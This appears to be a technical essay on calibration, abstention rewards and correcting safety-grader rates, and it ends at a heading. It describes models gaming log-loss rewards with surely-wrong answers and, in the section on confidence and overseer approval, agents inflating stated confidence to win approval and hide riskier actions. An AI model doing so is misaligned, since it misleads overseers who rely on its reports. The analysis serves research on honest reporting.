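Frontier models have improved quickly on tests that penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without searching the web. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for an error is 1. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. At launch in November 2025, the best of 36 models scored 4.8, and a model that always abstained would have come fourth.

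Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, argued that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which may fail can be useful in other work, such as writing code. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives current results for a revised set of questions released in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, at its "Max" setting, leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so comparing current scores with those from 2025 understates the progress.

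Accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 mean that Fable was wrong on about 12% of the questions. Its "hallucination rate" is nevertheless about 57%, because that measure ignores the questions a model gets right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

Fable failed to answer 21 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave a wrong answer to 12 of those 21, a hallucination rate of about 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. GPT-5 at launch, tested on the older questions, also had a high hallucination rate, but the figures behind it were very different.

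| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when it maximizes its expected score. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 100% confidence in 70 of its 100 answers and 60% confidence in the other 30. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it should answer all 100 questions. It can expect 88 right and 12 wrong, for a net score of 76 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it abstained on the 30 uncertain questions, its hallucination rate would be zero, but its net score would fall to 70.

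Versions of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. Its result is consistent with a 2025 finding by Jackson and colleagues that models with little knowledge can still be good at indicating when they lack an answer.

How a company combines these measures can also create odd incentives. According to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% in its overall index of model intelligence, and the share of non-hallucinations a weight of 5%. If Fable replaced one abstention in every hundred questions with a right answer, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, which would add 0.10 points to the index. But its 12 errors would be divided by the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would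 rise from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14 points. A model that knew more would therefore score slightly lower on the index, even though its net score would rise by a point.

AA-Omniscience doesn't test whether models follow a stated penalty, because its prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but not how much better. If we rescore Fable's answers with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, they score about 43 points per 100 questions, well above the 0 points for always abstaining. With a penalty of 9, they score about −29. Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty, but it would have to withhold at least 4 of its 12 wrong answers per 100 questions to score above zero.

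## Training that rewards honest confidence

Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt makes many models guess less, but they still guess too often. Developers can instead build the penalty, or a score for stated confidence, into the training that follows pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model tries several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

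A model's most probable answer to a question has probability *p* of being right. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A second reward adds to this a proper score for the model's stated confidence. A third gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong answer. The table shows the expected reward when the model gives its most probable answer and, where confidence is scored, reports it honestly.

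| Reward | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 80% | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Give the most probable answer and state any confidence |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 | Give the most probable answer and report *p* |
| Correctness plus log loss | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.30 | Below about 65%, give a surely wrong answer and report 0% |
| Three levels, *L* = 1 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer if *p* is above 50%, otherwise abstain |

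### Why the choice of proper score matters

The second row comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the stated confidence. The reward is *c* − (*q* − *c*)². On average the first part earns *p*, and the Brier part costs (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward is

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

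The reported confidence *q* appears only in the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p*. An honest model's expected reward is therefore *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model that gives an answer certain to be wrong and reports *q* = 0 is perfectly calibrated, but it gets a reward of 0, which is less than *p*² for any answer with a chance of being right.

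With log loss in place of the Brier score, an honest model expects

*p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 50% this is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, reported at 0% confidence, still earns 0, so the model does better by giving that answer instead. The same holds whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness shrinks this range but doesn't remove it. If a right answer earns 5 points instead of 1, the model still does better with the wrong answer when its best answer has less than about a 2% chance.

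Damani and colleagues give the general condition that, at every stated confidence *p*, the loss for a right answer must not exceed the loss for a wrong answer by more than the reward for correctness. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which is never above 1. For log loss, it is log((1 − *p*)/*p*), which has no upper limit.

One test of this used a guessing game with five possible outcomes. The model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer. Training with the Brier term produced 34% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The model trained with log loss gave the invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time, which resulted in zero accuracy and perfect calibration. On a realistic question-answering task, though, the log-loss version was only slightly less accurate than the Brier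 version (59.5% against 62.1%), so the bad incentive does not always lead to this behavior.

Removing the correctness reward makes training worse, even with the Brier score. If a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected score is −*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that its answer is correct. That score is equally good at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. When Damani and colleagues trained an already capable model this way, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. A proper score rewards honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but it does not ensure that the model gives its best answer.

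*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving correctness more weight than the Brier term. With equal weights, the expected reward is *p*², where *p* is the probability that the model's answer is correct. The slope of *p*² is close to zero when *p* is close to zero, so a model that is nearly always wrong on a question gains little from improving slightly. With a weight of 2 on correctness, the slope is at least 1 for every *p*.

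### Training with a Brier term

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question needs facts from two paragraphs, and for some questions the researchers removed one or both, so the model lacked the necessary evidence. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence score. The researchers also tested the model on six other datasets.

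| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | Brier | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The Brier term removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. It did less to improve how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that reported 62% confidence for every answer would have had a Brier score of about 0.24, not far above the trained model's 0.21. On the other datasets, the ECE was 0.21, which is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

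Most of the benefit came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The method also worked on OLMo 2 7B, where the ECE was 0.09, compared with 0.38 under the right-or-wrong reward. It worked less well on the newer Qwen3-8B (0.23 compared with 0.36).

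### What ordinary post-training does to calibration

The HotpotQA results complicate the view that post-training destroys calibration. People often cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for that view because it found worse calibration after reinforcement learning. With HotpotQA as the training task, the right-or-wrong reward lowered the ECE on that task from 0.53 to 0.37 but raised it on the other datasets from 0.40 to 0.46. In both cases the final ECE equals the model's error rate, as one would expect if the model always stated full certainty, and almost all its stated confidences were between 90% and 100%. Training made the model right more often on HotpotQA, so its certainty there became less unjustified. Its accuracy elsewhere hardly changed, so its extra confidence worsened its calibration. Training on mathematics had the same two effects (0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics, 0.45 to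 0.49 elsewhere). For Qwen3-8B, the right-or-wrong reward made little difference to calibration.

These figures concern the confidence that a model states, whereas OpenAI measured the probabilities a model assigned to options A to D. The two can differ. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues, which found that models trained on human feedback were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Nakkiran and colleagues, who found many instruction-following models overconfident, used a third measure, agreement among sampled answers. Post-training harmed calibration in several experiments, but whether it does so, and by how much, depends on the measure, the task and the reward. An ordinary reward gives a model no incentive to state its confidence honestly.

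### Rewards with three levels

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a reward that also gave −1 for abstaining. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B with search results supplied, averaged over four question-answering benchmarks.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Score with *L* = 1 |
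|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | −16 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 5 |
| Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 26 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward practically eliminated abstention. For every 100 questions, the model trained with the three-level reward gave 8 fewer right answers than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but also 29 fewer wrong ones. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the three-level model abstained 84.5% of the time, while some of the other models answered nearly all of them wrong.

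Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining and concluded that zero was best, but they scored the results with abstention worth zero. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model they trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher than the one trained with zero (about 52 points per 100 questions, against 49). The experiment doesn't identify one correct reward for abstaining, because the best reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is for the user than no answer.

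In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each error penalty. On hard problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised its abstention rate to 34%. If both models were scored with a penalty of 10, the one trained with no penalty would get about −25 points per 100 problems, and the one trained with a penalty of 10 would get about 35. Training can therefore produce a model that does well at a demanding threshold, at least on problems like those it trained on.

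A single model given the penalty in its prompt did less well than the separate models. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points as the stated penalty went from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points across the separate models. It also did slightly worse than a model trained throughout on the average penalty of 3.6, which suggests that it mostly learned one compromise between the penalties, much as Moon's trained model failed to learn a general rule. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest using the separate models in sequence, starting with the most cautious and moving to a less cautious one after each abstention. On MATH, this got 90% of problems right with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem, while a majority vote over 16 attempts by the least cautious model got 91%.

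### When training collapses into abstention

The same researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with penalties of up to 20. At a penalty of 10, the model began abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, but later abstained on only about 10% of them. At a penalty of 20, it learned to abstain on everything and never recovered. Always abstaining was not sensible even under such a severe penalty, because it scored zero, while the model trained at 10 would have scored 56 points per 100 puzzles under the same penalty of 20.

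A tiny reward for abstaining can also make a search agent abstain almost every time. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia before answering, with 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. It got 49% right. They then added 0.05 points for abstaining. With that reward, a model should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%, but this one abstained 99.9% of the time. Abstaining is much easier to learn than a search that takes several steps. Training the model first on 5,000 examples of successful searches prevented the problem, and it still answered more than half the questions even when the reward for abstaining was 0.8.

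Che and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining, *v* the log-odds of answering, and *m* = *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* the expected points from an answer. For a single question, training changes *v* in proportion to

*a*(1 − *a*) × [*m* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)].

The term with *β* comes from the KL penalty, a common safeguard that pulls the model back towards its starting point *v*₀. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both the reward and this pull. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times, so both have little effect on a model that has almost stopped answering.

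This would do little harm if each question had its own *v*, because *v* would then fall only where answering loses points. But in a real model the questions share parameters, so if answering everything would lose points on average, training may push *v* down for all questions before the model has learned to tell them apart. Meanwhile the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress to the developer.

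They tested the explanation on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of questions it could and couldn't answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering, across 500 questions it knew well, fell from essentially 100% to under 1% in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast in a single run, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The experiments don't show how often ordinary training makes models stop answering questions they know, because the researchers chose mixtures in which answering everything would lose points, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing in its first word.

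A common training method can also change the effective penalty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. If 15 of 16 replies abstain and one answers, the answer's adjusted reward is √15 if it is right and −√15 if it is wrong, whatever the original penalty. A penalty of 9 then acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 90% to 50%. Wei and colleagues' *TruthRL* used GRPO with a penalty of 1, so its threshold was already 50%. Its model, given search results, was also right about half the time when it answered every question on the benchmark it trained on, so answering did not lose reward on average. Che and colleagues suggest these two facts as reasons why *TruthRL* did not collapse.

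### Judging the answer separately

Their remedy is to make the model answer every question in training, reward it for correctness and for a good Brier score on its confidence, and apply the abstention threshold only afterwards. Because the model can't abstain during training, it can't collapse into always abstaining. At a fixed threshold, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal state and did not test whether the model could learn to state it in words.

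Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, went further and left the answering model unchanged. They used 8,000 marked answers to trivia questions to train a separate version of Qwen3-14B to judge whether a proposed answer was right, and showed an answer only if its judged probability of being right was above a threshold. Compared with using the original model's own judgement of its answers, after recalibration, this raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

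On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector beat the original judgement but still scored below a model that always abstains. The researchers also tried four forms of reinforcement learning on the answering model, but the differences between them were inconclusive. The twelve reinforcement learning runs took 24 hours in total, compared with 2 hours for three runs of the selector.

A judge of this kind can also work while the model is still reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read a model's internal state after each word fragment and estimate the chance that the final answer would be right. The system stops when that estimate falls below the value of abstaining. If the estimates were exact, this rule would do at least as well on average as letting the model finish every time. But it could do worse than waiting until a fixed point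 in the reasoning to decide, because some unpromising attempts recover.

Phi-3 alone solved 16% of olympiad mathematics problems. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, it solved 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the other methods. Qwen2.5 rose from 43% to 91% at the same abstention rate, compared with 75% for the other methods. Stopping early also saved most of the computation that rejecting problems before starting them would have saved.

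Both of these judges were trained on log loss. That was dangerous when one model both chose the answer and reported its confidence, because the model could lower its loss by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and reporting near-zero confidence. It is harmless here because the judges cannot change the answer.

### When confidence buys permission to act

Damani and colleagues' reward gives the model an incentive to report its confidence honestly because the extra points depend on the answer and not on the stated confidence. Lovén and colleagues study the case where the extra points do depend on stated confidence. In their model, an AI agent chooses an action and states its confidence, which an overseer uses to decide whether to approve the action. The agent earns a Brier-type score with weight *w*_C, plus a task reward *R* with weight *w*_A if the overseer approves.

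Suppose the overseer approves any action with a stated confidence of at least 90%, and the agent's true chance of success is 60%. Overstating it by 30 points costs 0.3² × *w*_C = 0.09*w*_C and gains *w*_A*R*. With *R* = 1, the agent does better by exaggerating unless the calibration score has more than about 11 times the weight of the task reward. If the chance of approval rises smoothly with the stated confidence, the exaggeration is approximately

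*w*_A × *R* × (slope of the approval chance) / (2*w*_C).

With a slope of 1, *R* = 1 and a calibration weight ten times the task weight, an agent that believes 60% maximizes its expected reward by reporting 65%. An overseer would need hundreds of outcomes to detect this five-point difference.

From this setting they derive the "behavioral credibility trilemma". If the most useful action on some tasks has a chance of success below the approval threshold, an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success and get approval, because an honest report on those tasks leads to refusal. The agent can have any two of the three by asking permission, exaggerating, or choosing a safer and less useful action, if one that is safe enough exists. The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions, so the calculation of how much an agent gains by exaggerating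 is more informative.

The trilemma requires a stronger calibration than usual, because each report must match the chance of success on that particular task. Suppose half of an agent's actions have a 100% chance of success and half have 84%. If the agent always reports 92%, it is calibrated in the ordinary sense and every action passes a 90% threshold, but its reports don't help the overseer decide which actions to stop. An agent that looks calibrated in an ordinary audit may therefore be hiding its riskier actions in this way.

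The analysis also assumes that the agent knows its exact chance of success and makes a single decision, whereas real models have only rough estimates and often act in many steps. Lovén and colleagues present it as a simplified description of what training rewards, not of how a model thinks. They also prove that, under certain conditions, gradual training moves a model away from honest reports even if it never reasons about approval. They tested their predictions on three families of open models by generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest combined reward. The results supported the predictions, but they are weaker evidence about full training because the experiments only tested selection among outputs.

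The assumption that some tasks exceed the agent's reliable ability is easy to accept. Developers decide whether the agent is rewarded for approval. If training scores every answer and every stated confidence in the same way, and developers introduce the threshold only after training, the agent gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. The incentive returns if developers later train the agent on the tasks it completed with approval, or favour versions that need less supervision. Lovén and colleagues propose, among other solutions, separating the roles so that whatever estimates the chance of success has no stake in whether the overseer approves.

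## Turning a safety grader's probabilities into verdicts and rates

A safety grader gains nothing from calling another model's reply harmful or harmless. In a typical safety evaluation, developers send the model being tested a large set of prompts, many of them requests for dangerous help. The grader reads each prompt and reply along with written criteria, then returns a label or a score. The developers choose a threshold to turn scores into labels, and report the share of replies labeled harmful as the headline rate.

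Evaluators who test a model against deliberate attacks often count an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of many attempts. A grader that wrongly flags 6% of harmless replies has about a 71% chance of flagging at least one of 20 failed attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the reported success rates of several attack methods dropped significantly after correcting for such false alarms.

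### One set of replies, three rates

Suppose a perfectly calibrated grader assigns these probabilities to 1,000 replies:

| Probability of harm | Replies | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 18 |
| 30% | 80 | 24 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 |

The true rate is 6%. (The number of harmful replies would vary by chance, usually by no more than 12 either way, but the example ignores this.)

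If the developers flag every reply above 50%, they flag 20 replies and report a rate of 2%. Those 20 include 18 harmful replies, so the grader misses the other 42. If they flag everything above 25%, they flag 100 replies and report 10%. That catches 42 harmful replies but adds 58 false alarms. If they average the probabilities instead, they get (900 × 0.02 + 80 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.90)/1,000, which is 6%.

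Counting flags treats every probability above the threshold as 100% and every other probability as 0%. The resulting rate is right only if the number of false alarms equals the number of misses, and calibration doesn't ensure that. No threshold gives 6% with this grader, because counting can produce only 0%, 2%, 10% or 100%.

Counting flagged replies can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose the same grader gives 970 of a second model's replies a 2% probability of being harmful and the other 30 a 90% probability. About 46 of the 1,000 replies are harmful, or 4.6%, so the second model is safer than the first. But flagging replies above 50% gives the second model a rate of 3% and the first a rate of 2%.

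*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language models as judges, measured this kind of error in estimates of how many responses deserved a rating of at least 7. Counting raw scores of 7 or more was typically off by 24 percentage points. Counting after calibrating the scores was still off by about 11 points, while averaging calibrated probabilities was off by almost nothing. However, the average of the human labels, used without the judge, did equally well. The test therefore shows that averaging adds little bias when the labelled data resemble the new data, but it doesn't show that the judge's scores improved the estimate.

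The results for *SignalCount* (2026), a system that quickly estimates how many records meet a condition, are more favourable to thresholds. Counting with a threshold of 0.35, chosen on other data, had a median error of 21.6%, lower than the error from averaging. But the error was 157.5% with a threshold of 0.1 and 88.3% with a threshold of 0.9. The designers chose averaging, partly because it doesn't depend on finding the right threshold.

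### A threshold for acting on one reply

Developers may also use the grader to decide whether to block a reply, and then they do need a threshold. Let *M* be the cost of releasing a harmful reply and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless one. If the probability of harm is *p*, releasing the reply has an expected cost of *pM* and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Blocking is cheaper when

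*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10. Chow's rule for abstention comes from the same kind of comparison. With a loss of 1 for each false alarm and 9 for each miss, the policies compare as follows on the 1,000 replies.

| Policy | Flagged | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 60 | 0 | 540 |
| Flag above 50% | 20 | 42 | 2 | 380 |
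| Flag above 10% | 100 | 18 | 58 | 220 |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 0 | 940 | 940 |

Flagging replies above 10% is the best policy for blocking, but it is a poor way to estimate how many replies are harmful, since it flags 100 when only 60 in the whole set are harmful. The developers accept 58 false alarms because they consider a miss much worse. They can use a threshold to decide which replies to block and average the same probabilities to report the rate of harmful replies.

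### Correcting a count of flags

Many graders return only a yes or no, so there are no probabilities to average. Epidemiologists faced the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that now bears their names. It uses the grader's sensitivity (*Se*), the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity (*Sp*), the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is *θ*, the grader flags a share

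*f* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *θ*).

The first term is the harmful replies it catches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

At a threshold of 50%, the grader flags 18 of the 60 harmful replies, a sensitivity of 0.30, and leaves 938 of the 940 harmless ones unflagged, a specificity of about 0.998. The reported rate is 2%, and the corrected rate is (0.02 + 0.998 − 1)/(0.30 + 0.998 − 1), or about 6%. At a threshold of 25%, the sensitivity is 0.70, the specificity is 0.938 and the reported rate is 10%, and the corrected rate is also about 6%.

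The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that if a grader has the same error rates on two models, the gap between their flagged rates is *J* times the true gap. With a threshold of 50%, *J* is about 0.30, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 3.

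False alarms matter most when the true rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a grader that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction hardly changes a flagged rate of 20%, but it lowers a flagged rate of 5% to about 2%. If the flagged rate is below 3.2%, the expected rate of false alarms, the corrected estimate is negative, and analysts normally replace it with zero. When SignalCount's developers tried the correction, it returned zero for every estimate where the true rate was below 1%.

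The correction can't help when an insensitive grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in a judge of customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the defects. A flagged rate of zero was compatible with many true rates, and only human labels could distinguish between them.

### How certain the corrected rate is

In practice nobody knows the grader's exact sensitivity and specificity. Developers estimate them by having people label some replies that the grader has also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper first released in November 2025, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the grader judges *n* replies, and people label *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

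[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / *J*².

The three terms in the numerator come from the limited number of graded replies, uncertainty about specificity and uncertainty about sensitivity. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples. In their simulations, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

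For the 1,000 replies with a threshold of 50%, and 100 labelled replies of each kind, the formula without the adjustments gives 6% plus or minus 4.5 points. Grading a million more replies would reduce the margin only to 3.4 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

With a threshold of 25%, *J* is more than twice as large, but the margin rises to 7.6 points. Most replies are harmless, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate has a large effect. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the human labels unequally, in the ratio

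*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*f* − 1) × √((1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *Se*)).

Here the ratio is about 4, and using 160 harmless and 40 harmful replies reduces the margin to 6.4 points. Developers can't always choose the ratio, though, because nobody knows for certain whether a reply is harmful until someone has labelled it.

They could also ignore the grader, have people label 200 randomly chosen replies, and report the share that are harmful. At a true rate of 6%, the margin would be 3.3 points, smaller than any of those above. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected grader does better than this method with the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the corrected grader has lower variance only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, even if it grades unlimited replies. At a true rate of 1%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to exceed 99% for it to have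 lower variance.

Seven language models were tested as judges of conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. Safety evaluators often deal with rates of a few per cent, where the requirement is strictest.

### Comparing two models with one set of error rates

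Critics of the correction published two main objections in 2026. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that dividing by *J* magnifies every error in the inputs, so the result is unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1. In the example, measuring sensitivity as 0.20 instead of 0.30 would raise the corrected rate from 6% to 9%.

The other objection is that the correction can mislead when developers save on labelling by measuring the grader's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. In the example, the grader flags 27 of the second model's 46 harmful replies, a sensitivity of about 0.58, because more of them are blatant than the first model's. If the developers use the first model's sensitivity of 0.30 instead, they correct the second model's flagged rate from 3% to 9.4%, when its true rate is 4.6%. The raw counts made this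 safer model look worse than the first by 1 point, and the correction increases the gap to 3.4 points.

Fiedler found a similar reversal with real data. Two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were as follows.

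| Estimate | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals, to warn of such failures. But these diagnostics looked acceptable on mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, and the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

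Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied the most common use of such comparisons, which is to test a new version of an agent against the old one. The data were 20 pairs of coding agents whose patches had already passed or failed a set of tests. Reusing the old version's error rates raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is noise, which the correction also divides by *J*. But the judges also accepted failed patches more often when the agent was more capable, so error rates measured on an old model may be a poor guide to a better one. Li's evidence comes from coding, where tests settle the answer, and safety evaluators have no equally clear standard.

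### More efficient estimators

Developers can use the human labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the grader's flagged rate and adds the average difference between the human and grader labels on the replies that people checked. Suppose people check 200 replies at random and find 12 harmful ones, while the grader flags 4 of the same 200. The grader's rate on those replies is 4 percentage points too low, so the developers add 4 points to its 2% rate on the 1,000 replies and get 6%.

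A refinement called PPI++ starts with the human labels instead:

estimate = human rate + *λ* × (flagged rate on the 1,000 replies − flagged rate on the 200).

The estimate does not use the grader when *λ* is 0 and is the same as PPI when *λ* is 1. The developers choose the *λ* that gives the lowest variance, so a poor grader gets little weight. By contrast, the Rogan–Gladen correction relies entirely on the grader's flagged rate, however poor the grader is.

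Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best *λ* has the lowest variance possible. Two other methods match it. One is maximum likelihood, which finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that best explain all the labels together. The other replaces each grader label with the share of such replies that people found harmful. Ordinary PPI comes next and Rogan–Gladen last. Their formulas give these margins for the example, with a threshold of 50% and 200 extra replies that people label at random:

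| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.3 |
| PPI | 3.0 |
| PPI++ | 2.9 |
| PPI++ using probabilities instead of flags | 2.8 |

Even the best method improves only slightly on human labels alone, because this grader misses most of the harmful replies. Averaging the grader's probabilities over the 1,000 replies would give a margin of about 0.9 points with no new labels, but only if the developers can trust its calibration.

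Chen and colleagues also compared the methods using people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with only 40 to 50 votes per comparison serving as human labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and its equivalents, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, the widest of which rules out almost nothing. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

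Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, modify maximum likelihood by restricting the grader's error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. In one test, they used Llama 3.3 70B as the grader to estimate how often Alpaca-7B, an early open model, gave unsafe replies. The restriction lowered the mean squared error by around 9% compared with the best existing methods. Sorting the replies into groups by the grader's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered it by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. A 30% fall in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller.

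The drawback is that if the range excludes the true error rates, the estimate stays biased however much data the developers collect. Shen and colleagues note that when failures are rare, a mistake about the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate more than a mistake about sensitivity does.

Thresholds also discard information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with averaging calibrated scores on 9,999 pairs of replies. The typical error was 6.1 points for the correction with the best threshold and 0.4 points for averaging. But averaging did much worse when the labelled replies had a different balance of outcomes from the new ones.

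### When the base rate changes

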